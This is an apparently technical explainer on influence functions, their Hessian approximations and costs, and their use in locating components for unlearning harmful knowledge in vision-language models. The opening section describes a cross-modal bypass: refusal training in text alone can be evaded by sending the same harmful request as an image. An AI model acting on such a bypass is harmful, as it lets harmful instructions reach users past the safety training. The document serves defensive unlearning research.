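# Influence functions for locating the model components that carry knowledge across modalities: method, cost and reliability

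## What influence functions measure and what it means to locate knowledge

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had been given slightly more weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to study how much a single data point can change an estimate, and machine-learning researchers now use it to trace a neural network's outputs back to the training examples that influenced them. Some have since used the same calculation to identify the parts of the model through which an example has its effect, and then changed only those parts.

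*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical problem of this kind. A company about to offer a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, wants it to stop giving out harmful information such as instructions for building a bomb. The company has harmful examples in text or in images, but rarely matched sets of both, because collecting and aligning them costs too much. It therefore trains the model to refuse in one modality only. An attacker with only ordinary access to the model can then send the request through the other modality, for instance by rendering the words as a picture. The company can still choose, at little expense, which of the model's weights the training may alter. The paper's method, CrossInf, makes this choice by computing influence between the harmful training examples and a few probe examples in the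 other modality.

### From a reweighted example to a change in loss

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss. The loss on an example is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next word. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every weight, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. In a model with one weight, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the loss. High curvature means the loss forms a narrow valley, where even a small shift of the weight from the bottom raises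 the loss a lot.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the influence function in a few lines. Training on $n$ examples finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and find the minimum again:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

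At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the new weights differ from the old ones by a small shift $\Delta$. The gradient of $R$ at the new weights is then roughly its gradient at the old ones, which is zero because training had reached a minimum, plus the Hessian $H$ times $\Delta$. The other term already contains the small factor $\varepsilon$, so using the old weights there costs next to nothing. What remains is $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the change in the weights per unit of extra weight on the example:

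$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

To get the effect on some other loss, say the loss on a target example $t$, multiply this change by the target's own gradient:

$$I(z,t) = -\nabla L(t,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that more weight on $z$ would raise the target loss, and a negative value means that it would lower the loss. Deleting $z$ is equivalent to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

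*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula differently. It defines a response function, which maps each value of $\varepsilon$ to the weights that training would produce at that value, and takes the tangent at $\varepsilon = 0$. An influence function is therefore a linear approximation that is accurate near the current model, with no guarantee of accuracy further away.

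The inverse Hessian is the awkward part of the formula, but leaving it out and comparing only the two gradients can give wrong results. When Koh and Liang did this for a small classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, although many of them did harm. They describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' resistance. An example can move the model a long way if its gradient points in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrain, because moving that way barely increases the loss on the other examples.

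### A model with one weight

Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $\theta x$ and is trained on three points, $(x, y) =$ (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4), with half the squared error as its loss. The best slope is $\theta = 2$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is also 2.

At this slope the model predicts 2 for the point (1, 3), which is 1 too low. The gradient is −1, so a steeper slope would reduce the loss. The influence of (1, 3) on the weight is therefore −(1/2) × (−1) = 0.5. Suppose the target is the point (3, 5). The model predicts 6, so the target loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3 × (6 − 5) = 3. The influence of (1, 3) on the target loss is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so this training point increases the target loss.

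If we delete the point, setting $\varepsilon = -1/3$ in the formula gives a predicted slope of about 1.83 and a predicted drop of 0.5 in the target loss. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of 1.8 and a drop of 0.42. The prediction has the right sign and is reasonably close in size, considering that the deletion removes a third of the data.

The point (2, 4), by contrast, lies exactly on the fitted line, so its gradient is zero and so is its influence on every possible target. A point can therefore have no influence even though the model could hardly have learned it better, which matters when influence is used to locate knowledge.

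### What the formula assumes, and where it came from

Training must have reached a minimum, because the derivation sets the gradient to zero. The loss must also have second derivatives and be strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that the Hessian has an inverse and training can lead to only one set of weights.

Large neural networks routinely violate the first and third of these. Engineers stop training early. The loss has many minima, flat directions and directions that curve downward, and when a network has more weights than training examples, as Bae and colleagues note, the minimum it ends in depends on where it started. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. Koh and Liang point out that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the weights, so damping slightly changes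 the problem under study. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights also has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so every application to such a model uses a substitute.

Statisticians first developed influence functions for small problems. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study how robust different estimators are to small disturbances. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, examined when a fitted regression reflects a few odd cases more than the general pattern. Their example was a Florida cloud-seeding experiment with 24 observations.

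Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning and, in one case, used them to explain a model's errors. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal why, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores picked out the four children, each of them 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply the method to language models with at least 810 million parameters. All this work used influence functions to identify training examples,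 and identifying a model component requires a further step.

### The parts that can receive a score

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the influence of a training example as a sum with one term for each layer of the network, here a transformer. The sum is exact only if no curvature links the weights of different layers, which the usual approximation assumes. Each term measures one layer's contribution to the influence.

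A transformer represents each word or word fragment as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vectors as a shared channel, the residual stream, from which each layer reads and to which it adds its results. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions in the text. It uses three matrices to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Where the query at one position matches the key at another, the value from that other position flows across, and an output matrix writes it back into the stream. The feed-forward part then treats each position separately: it expands the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. With $h$ for the vectors entering the layer, and leaving out normalisation,

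$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

In Barez and colleagues' summary, attention mostly routes and combines information, while the feed-forward parts often retrieve facts.

Balaji and colleagues freeze all of these matrices and train LoRA adapters instead. A LoRA adapter is a pair of thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to an existing weight matrix. They use rank 32, so the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Each adapted matrix in each layer, such as the query projection of layer 15, is one layer-module pair (Balaji and colleagues call it a "block") and receives one score. The score is therefore about the effect of an addition to that matrix, and it reflects only indirectly what the frozen matrix learned in the model's original training.

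A vision-language model also needs a fusion mechanism, which passes image information to the language model. The three models in the CrossInf experiments use very different fusion mechanisms.

- LLaVA-1.5 has a projector, a small network of two layers that converts the output of an image encoder into vectors like those the language model receives for words. From there on, image and text go through the same layers.
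- InstructBLIP puts a module called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. Its 32 learned query tokens collect information from the image by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. Whatever the image shows has to fit through those 32 tokens.
- IDEFICS brings the image in at many depths. Gated cross-attention layers sit among the ordinary layers of the language model, and at each of them the text can draw on the image again, in an amount that a learned gate controls.

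Balaji and colleagues chose models whose language parts all belong to the LLaMA family, so that fusion would be the main difference between them. But the image encoders also differ, and IDEFICS has 9 billion parameters while the others have 7 billion, so comparing the models gives only suggestive evidence about fusion.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of unlearning. It divides the training data into a forget set, the examples whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is statistically close, in both weights and outputs, to a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The formal version sets numerical bounds on how far the two may differ. Influence functions fit this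 definition because the estimate for $\varepsilon = -1/n$ is an estimate of the retrained model.

Safety work uses the word "unlearning" more loosely. Balaji and colleagues use a forget set of harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from public collections, and do not retrain a reference model without it. Their training loss has one term that pushes the model away from the harmful answers, one that pulls it towards a fixed refusal, and one that keeps its behaviour on harmless inputs close to that of a frozen copy. The training succeeds if the model stops giving harmful answers, but the model can still contain the information. Balaji and colleagues suspect that this kind of training may mostly reshape refusals.

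Many unlearning methods first locate the target knowledge and then update only that part of the model. They do this because, according to Sarwar and colleagues, models spread knowledge over shared representations, so removing one association can easily damage others. Sarwar and colleagues also warn that the success of methods that prune or freeze parts of a network depends on locating the target precisely. Researchers have meant quite different things by "locating" it.

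### Storing, using and changing

Locating knowledge can mean finding the weights that store it. *AI Engram* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this, borrowed from the neuroscience of memory. Removing the right part of the weights should delete a concept, and inserting that part into a model should supply the concept, with unrelated knowledge left intact in both cases. Researchers often accept weaker evidence, such as showing that a simple classifier can recover the information from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues are right to advise caution about what such a finding implies, because a layer can contain information that the model doesn't use.

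Locating knowledge can also mean finding the components that a behaviour depends on when the model runs, which is what causal tracing tests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a text prompt asking which city the Space Needle is in. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and sees where the probability recovers. Causal tracing changes activations during a single run and leaves the weights alone, although researchers have often read its results as a map of where the model stores facts.

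The remaining meaning is leverage, which means that changing the component is an efficient way to change the behaviour. A component can meet this definition without meeting the other two. Hase and colleagues object to the common practice of confirming a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes, since a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary, or the best one, or that an edit elsewhere would have failed. In GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, the editing method ROME replaced facts almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, with average scores above 96%. It is implausible that each fact is stored in nearly every layer, so the success of these edits does not show where the facts are stored.

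A component's term in the influence sum is large when a small change to its weights would move both the loss on the forget set and the loss on the probe examples, after correcting for curvature. A component can meet this condition without storing the information. For example, a matrix near the output that could turn any answer into a refusal might score very highly while storing nothing about explosives. A component that does store a fact can also score low, as with the point (2, 4) above. When a model already gives an answer with near certainty, the gradient on that answer is close to zero in every component, no matter how well the weights encode the fact.

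Even as a measure of leverage, the score holds only while the model does not change too much, as Koh and Liang acknowledged, but Balaji and colleagues unlearn for 1,000 training steps. They call the parameters they look for "most responsible for cross-modal generalization", which could have any of the three meanings. If it is a claim about leverage, it can be tested directly by training only the high-scoring components and checking whether the refusal transfers to the other modality better than it does after training all the components or the same number chosen at random.

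## Approximating the inverse Hessian in a large model

The influence formula needs two gradients and the inverse of the Hessian. The gradients are easy to compute, because training computes the same quantities at every step, but inverting the Hessian is infeasible. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian's 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries would fill about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. Standard inversion methods take a number of operations that grows with the cube of the matrix's width, here about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A processor that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about ten million years to complete them.

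LoRA makes the Hessian smaller, but its size is still a problem. A rank-32 adapter with 262,000 trainable parameters has a Hessian with 69 billion entries, which take up about 275 gigabytes at four bytes each, and each adapted matrix in every layer has its own adapter.

The formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with a vector, so it is enough to multiply the inverse by the target's gradient once and then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. Every practical method estimates that product, and almost all begin by replacing the Hessian with something simpler.

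### From the Hessian to one small matrix per layer

The loss has curvature because it is a curved function of the model's outputs and because those outputs are a curved function of the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first kind of curvature and ignores the second. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter* that the ignored part vanishes when the model predicts its training data almost perfectly. Otherwise, it can add or subtract curvature. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature, which makes it much safer to invert than the full Hessian.

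When the loss is a negative log probability, the Gauss-Newton matrix can be written with ordinary gradients alone:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$, and the outer product $g_i g_i^\top$ is the matrix of all pairwise products of its entries. The equality is exact only if the answers used to compute these gradients are sampled from the model's own predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* follows this rule. Kwon and colleagues use the actual training answers instead, which is simpler but can be quite inaccurate.

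In the earlier model with one weight, the Hessian was 2. If we draw the answers from the model's predictions, the average squared gradient is also 2 (half the squared error corresponds to a normal distribution with variance 1). If we use the actual answers, the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the average squared gradient is 2/3, and the influence of the point (1, 3) on the target comes out as 4.5 instead of 1.5. The better a model fits its training data, the smaller these gradients become, although the true curvature need not shrink.

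An average of $n$ outer products has rank at most $n$, so it has no inverse when there are more weights than examples. Damping makes it invertible by adding a positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by $1/(\mu+\lambda)$, so damping has little effect on steep directions and limits the multiplier for flat ones to $1/\lambda$. Both *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average curvature. The choice of $\lambda$ matters because flat directions carry a good deal of the information. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) restricted influence estimates to the steeper directions in two small image classifiers, and the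 estimates became clearly worse at predicting the results of retraining.

The remaining simplification produces the sum over layers on which component scores rest. It sets to zero every entry of $G$ that links weights in different layers, so that each layer's own part, $G_l$, can be inverted separately:

$$I(z,t) \approx -\sum_{l} v_l^\top (G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1} g_l$$

where $v_l$ and $g_l$ are the parts of the target's and the training example's gradients that belong to layer $l$.

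The discarded entries measure how similarly two layers move the model's outputs. Suppose two layers have one weight each, with a curvature of 2 in each and a link of 1 between them. Let the training gradient be 1 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2, let the target gradient be 1 in both, and leave out damping and the minus sign. If the link is ignored, layer 1 scores 0.5 and layer 2 scores 0.25. If it is included, upweighting the training example changes only layer 1's weight, because that change alone accounts for the training gradient in both layers. The total influence is then 0.5, all of it from layer 1.

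Even that division is not unique. If we multiply the inverse by the target gradient first, the same total of 0.5 splits into 0.33 for layer 1 and 0.17 for layer 2. So when layers interact, the influence formula doesn't determine how much of the total belongs to each. Dropping the links between layers gives a single answer, but only by assuming that the layers don't interact. Scoring every layer-module pair also means ignoring links within a layer, including the one between the query and key projections, although attention depends on their product.

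How much this loses in a transformer is unknown. Hong and colleagues measured the loss in networks that classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and were small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They tested the influence scores' predictions by retraining about 5,000 times per setting. In a network eight layers deep, trained for 1,000 passes through the data, cutting the links between layers caused 8% of the total approximation error but 47% of the total loss in predictive quality. In a network one layer deep, trained for 100 passes, cutting them caused 9% of the loss in quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that gives some reason for optimism. At the start of training, the links weaken relative to the rest of the Hessian as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens. But the proof covers only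 linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

### Solving by repeated steps

LiSSA, the method Koh and Liang used, never builds a matrix. It relies on the series 1/*a* = 1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + …, which holds for any *a* between 0 and 2 and has a counterpart for matrices. Starting from the target gradient $v$, it repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

where the step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the series to converge. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. There is a way to multiply $G$ by a vector without ever writing $G$ down, at about the cost of computing a gradient, and a small random batch of data is enough for each step. Memory is therefore modest, a few vectors as long as the list of weights.

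The difficulty with LiSSA is its running time. Ten terms of the series come within 0.1% of the answer when *a* = 0.5, but it takes about 460 terms to come within 1% when *a* = 0.01. A large network has directions of very different curvature, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps, and it has to run again for every new target.

Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps is roughly the same as adding a further $1/(\alpha J)$ of damping. Enough damping turns the inverse into a plain rescaling, and the influence score into a dot product of the two gradients. This probably explains a result of Kwon and colleagues, who ran LiSSA for only ten steps. On the text model Llama-2-13B-chat and the image generator Stable Diffusion, LiSSA sometimes failed outright, and after they rescaled the gradients it gave the same results as the dot product. Their comparisons therefore use a weak version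 of LiSSA.

### Factoring each layer

EK-FAC gets its economy from the way a weight matrix receives its gradient. At one position in a text, the gradient of a matrix is the outer product of two much shorter vectors: $a$, the activations entering the matrix, and $s$, the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. A matrix with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its part of $G$ has $(MP)^2$ entries. K-FAC, the older method on which EK-FAC builds, treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent, which gives

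$$G_l \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ is the large matrix formed by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, two matrices with 34 million entries in total replace one with 280 trillion.

Independence is a crude assumption. It fails wherever the inputs that activate a layer strongly are also the ones on which the model makes large errors. EK-FAC corrects part of the damage. The full calculation, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* carries it out, goes like this:

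1. Run the model over a sample of data, draw answers from its own predictions and average $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ to get $A$ and $S$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the directions along which each matrix only stretches a vector. This takes on the order of $M^3 + P^3$ operations.
3. Run over the data again and measure the actual average squared gradient along each combined direction. These $MP$ measured curvatures replace the ones that independence would imply.
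4. For each target, rotate its gradient into the new directions, divide each entry by the measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotate back. This takes on the order of $M^2P + MP^2$ operations.
5. Take the dot product with each training gradient, layer by layer.

Steps 1 to 3 are done only once per model, which is the main advantage over LiSSA. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that the corrected version is provably at least as close to the true matrix as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. However, it keeps K-FAC's directions, which may differ from the true ones.

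Researchers disagree about how much the correction helps. Hong and colleagues found that leaving it out was usually the largest single source of approximation error in their digit classifiers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, dropped it for text-only GPT-2-type models because it brought no clear improvement. However, they first compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length, and either step could hide an improvement.

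*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward weights and treated attention as fixed. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) did the same with the 8-billion-parameter text model Llama 3 in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*. A component ranking built this way can't compare an attention matrix with a feed-forward one.

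The other limit of EK-FAC is the memory it needs with LoRA. It stores $M^2 + P^2 + MP$ numbers for each matrix, three times the number of weights if the matrix is square. For a rank-32 adapter matrix with 4,096 inputs and 32 outputs, it stores 129 times as many numbers as there are weights, which uses up much of the memory LoRA saves. Kwon and colleagues doubt that EK-FAC can be used with LoRA at all, because EK-FAC needs gradients in the form of outer products. That seems too pessimistic, since the adapter matrices A and B are ordinary matrix multiplications, so their gradients at each position do have this form.

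Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA, which takes LiSSA's steps but passes each one through the EK-FAC inverse to even out the steep and flat directions. If it starts from zero with the right settings, the first step reproduces the EK-FAC answer and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. For an image classifier, the correlation with retraining results rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA scores averaged over several trained models. The largest model they tried was GPT-2. ASTRA also restores the links between layers, since its steps multiply by the whole of $G$. This helps in estimating the total influence but again makes it unclear which layer the influence belongs to.

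### Compressing the gradients, or ignoring curvature

Another family of methods compresses the gradients first. LoGra, published by Choe and colleagues in 2024, uses the same outer-product structure as EK-FAC. According to *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024), it projects the incoming activations and the outgoing gradients onto a few dimensions each, then builds a small gradient from the results without ever forming the full one. If each side of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix shrinks to 64 dimensions, the gradient falls from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. A curvature matrix of that width is easy to invert exactly. TrackStar, another such method, approximates the curvature matrix with the average outer product of the compressed gradients, again with one matrix per group of weights.

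When the gradients of $n$ examples are each compressed to $k$ numbers, forming and inverting the curvature matrix takes on the order of $nk^2 + k^3$ operations per layer, and storing the gradients means keeping $nk$ numbers. Storage then becomes the bottleneck. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that loading stored gradients takes about 96% of the time needed to answer a query. Compression can also lose the flat directions that Wang and colleagues found important.

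The option that needs the least compute is to leave out curvature and take the dot product $v_l^\top g_l$ in each layer, which requires one gradient per example and no fitting. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ranks the methods by how faithful they are to the original formula, with EK-FAC and ASTRA ahead of the projection methods and the dot product last. The dot product can give misleading comparisons between layers, because a layer with large gradients scores highly even if the loss curves so sharply there that its weights would hardly move.

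### DataInf

Kwon and colleagues designed DataInf for models with few trainable weights per layer, such as those with LoRA adapters. The average of many outer products is hard to invert, while a single outer product plus damping is easy. DataInf therefore inverts the matrix for each example separately and averages the inverses:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

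The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity, gives each inverse on the right directly:

$$\big(g g^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lambda + g^\top g}\Big)$$

Multiplying by the target gradient leaves nothing but vectors and dot products. For layer $l$,

$$r_l = \frac{1}{n\lambda_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_l - \frac{v_l^\top g_{l,i}}{\lambda_l + g_{l,i}^\top g_{l,i}}\; g_{l,i}\Big)$$

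and the layer's contribution to the influence of training example $k$ is $-r_l^\top g_{l,k}$. In practice, one computes the gradients, sets $\lambda_l$ from their average square, goes through the examples once to build $r_l$, and takes the dot products.

With $L$ layers of $D$ weights each, this approximation takes $O(nDL)$ operations, compared with $O(nD^2L + D^3L)$ for inverting each layer's matrix exactly. Memory falls from $O(D^2)$ to $O(D)$ if the program recomputes the gradients on each pass, because storing them all would take $nD$ numbers per layer.

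The drawback is that the average of several inverses is not generally the inverse of the average. For positive numbers, the average of the inverses is larger unless the numbers are all equal. Suppose damping is 1 and two layers have one weight each. The two training examples have gradients 1 and 3 in layer 1, and both have gradient 2 in layer 2.

| | Average squared gradient | Exact inverse | DataInf |
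|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (gradients 1 and 3) | 5 | 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3 |
| Layer 2 (gradients 2 and 2) | 4 | 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5 = 0.2 | (1/5 + 1/5)/2 = 0.2 |

If the product of the target gradient and the training gradient is the same in both layers, the exact formula ranks layer 2 above layer 1, but DataInf reverses the order. DataInf gives the exact score for layer 2, where the examples are alike, but nearly doubles the score for layer 1, where they differ.

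An error of this kind does much less harm to a ranking of training examples than to a ranking of layers. In a layer with only one weight, it multiplies every example's score by the same factor, so the order of the examples doesn't change, but it can still change the order of the layers. The experiments that support DataInf compare examples using scores summed over all layers, so they don't test whether DataInf ranks layers correctly.

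The Sherman–Morrison form also limits how much curvature DataInf can correct for. DataInf's approximate inverse subtracts a correction from the identity matrix and multiplies the result by $1/\lambda_l$. The eigenvalues of that correction add up to less than 1, so DataInf can shrink at most one direction per layer by more than half. The exact inverse shrinks every direction whose curvature exceeds the damping by more than half. In all other directions, DataInf stays within a factor of two of the plain dot product divided by $\lambda_l$. Since $\lambda_l$ is proportional to the layer's average squared gradient, much of DataInf's effect on a comparison between layers is to raise the scores of those with small gradients.

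Kwon and colleagues prove that the error in the approximate inverse is at most $2/\lambda_l^3$ times the average squared size of the difference between each example's matrix and the average over all examples. If no entry of a gradient exceeds some fixed limit, the size of this difference grows at most in proportion to the number of weights in the layer, so the error in the inverse grows at most with the square of that number. The score multiplies the inverse by two gradients, so their lengths must also stay bounded for its error to grow no faster than the square. The result supports using DataInf on small adapters, but it gives no useful figure for a real layer, because $\lambda_l$ is usually tiny and the bound divides by its cube.

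To measure the error, Kwon and colleagues added LoRA adapters to the value matrices of RoBERTa-large, a text-only model with 355 million parameters. They trained it on four classification tasks with 20% of the labels flipped, and computed exact influence values, with one matrix per layer, for comparison. On paraphrase recognition at rank 1, DataInf's correlation with the exact values was 0.64, against 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf also correlated better than both at ranks 2 and 4, though its correlation generally fell with rank, as the bound suggests it might.

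A correlation of 0.64 means that DataInf accounts for about 40% of the variation in the exact scores, even with the smallest possible adapter. The comparison stops at rank 4 because the exact calculation for the paraphrase task took more than 18 hours at rank 8. Balaji and colleagues use rank 32 in models about 20 times as large. At rank 32, the same adapters would have eight times as many weights as at rank 4, and the bound would be 64 times as high.

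DataInf can still be useful when its scores are inexact. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of arithmetic problem and checked whether the training examples ranked as most helpful for a test problem were of the same type. With DataInf, 99.9% were, compared with 26% for the dot product. In a similar test on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the examples had to match the style of an image, and 69% did with DataInf, compared with 53% for the dot product.

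The methods' computational requirements, without constant factors, compare as follows. $J$ is the number of LiSSA steps and $k$ is the length of a compressed gradient.

| Method | Operations | Numbers stored for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse, one matrix per layer | $nD^2L + D^3L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA | $J$ steps, each about as costly as a gradient, for every target | $D$ |
| EK-FAC | $nDL + (M^3+P^3)L$ once, then $(M^2P+MP^2)L$ for every target | $M^2+P^2+MP$ |
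| Gradient projection | $nDL + (nk^2+k^3)L$ | $nk + k^2$ |
| DataInf | $nDL$ for every target | $D$ |
| Dot product | $nDL$ | $D$ |

Kwon and colleagues' table lists LiSSA at $O(nD^2L)$ operations, which makes DataInf look better than it is. They say in a footnote that a faster version of LiSSA, which is the one they ran, takes a number of operations of the same order as DataInf.

### Measured running times

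Kwon and colleagues computed 4,500 influence values for RoBERTa-large with rank-4 adapters on one A40 graphics processor. The computation took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and 11,279 seconds with the exact inverse. Measurements from 2026 cover much larger jobs.

*ATHENA* (2026) reports the largest reduction in computing time. It scores about 560,500 time steps of training data for a 3.3-billion-parameter model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Computing full gradients took 8,004.6 GPU-hours, and inverting the curvature matrix took another 50. Compressing the gradients and truncating the matrix reduced these times to 23.2 and 2.5 GPU-hours. Most of the original computing time was due to memory limits, since the full gradients were so large that the program could handle only one example at a time.

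EK-FAC still takes a lot of compute by comparison. In a large test of attribution methods for language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recorded 2,426 GPU-hours. EK-FAC jobs took 820 of them, although they covered only three methods and part of the test grid. Most of that time went into scoring, because every document needs its own gradient of 130 million numbers, rotated into the eigenvectors of 496 modules. Checking attribution scores can take much more compute than producing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 190 GPU-hours to fit EK-FAC and compute scores for small text models, and about 5,700 hours on faster processors to train 275 models, nearly all of them to test whether the scores were right.

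*LoRIF* describes influence calculations for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. It claims to be the first to make such calculations reusable at that scale, so that a new query does not require recomputing every training gradient.

These figures are hard to compare because the hardware differs and the timings cover different steps. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* measures time from when the model begins to load, whereas *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library with its own speed tests, leaves out loading and data preparation.

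The reported times are also for a harder job than scoring components, since nearly all the time goes into searching a large body of training data for influential examples. Someone who wants to score the parts of a vision-language model needs gradients only for a forget set, a small probe set and enough data to estimate curvature. At *ATHENA*'s rate of about 0.15 GPU-seconds per time step, 1,000 gradients would take two and a half minutes. A larger model would be slower, but hardly slow enough to make computing time the main reason for choosing a crude approximation. With so few examples, it may well be practical to compute the scores by two methods and check whether both rank the layers in the same order.

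### When examples share a loss

All these methods assume that each training example has its own term in the loss. Contrastive training, which produced CLIP and many other image encoders, breaks that assumption. It takes a batch of image-caption pairs, computes the similarity $S_{k,j}$ of every caption $k$ to every image $j$, and trains the model to pick out the right image for each caption and the right caption for each image. The loss for caption $k$ is

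$$-\log \frac{e^{S_{k,k}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{k,j}}}$$

Image $n$ appears in this sum for every caption in the batch, and it is an incorrect match for all but its own. One therefore cannot study pair $n$ by increasing the weight of a single term.

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* splits the influence of a pair in two. The positive part is easy: increase the weight of the two terms in which the image and its caption are each other's right answer, and apply the usual formula. For the negative part, the method multiplies $e^{S_{k,n}}$ by a number $\zeta$ wherever image $n$ is a wrong answer, and does the same for its caption. At $\zeta = 1$ nothing has changed, and at $\zeta = 0$ the pair has vanished from everyone else's loss. The slope at $\zeta = 1$ then plays the role that the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ plays in the ordinary derivation. For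 caption $k$ the slope is

$$\frac{e^{S_{k,n}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{k,j}}}$$

which is the probability that the model would wrongly match caption $k$ with image $n$. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake.) The gradient of the sum of these probabilities, multiplied by the inverse Hessian, gives the negative part. A pair's influence therefore depends on which other pairs happened to share its batch.

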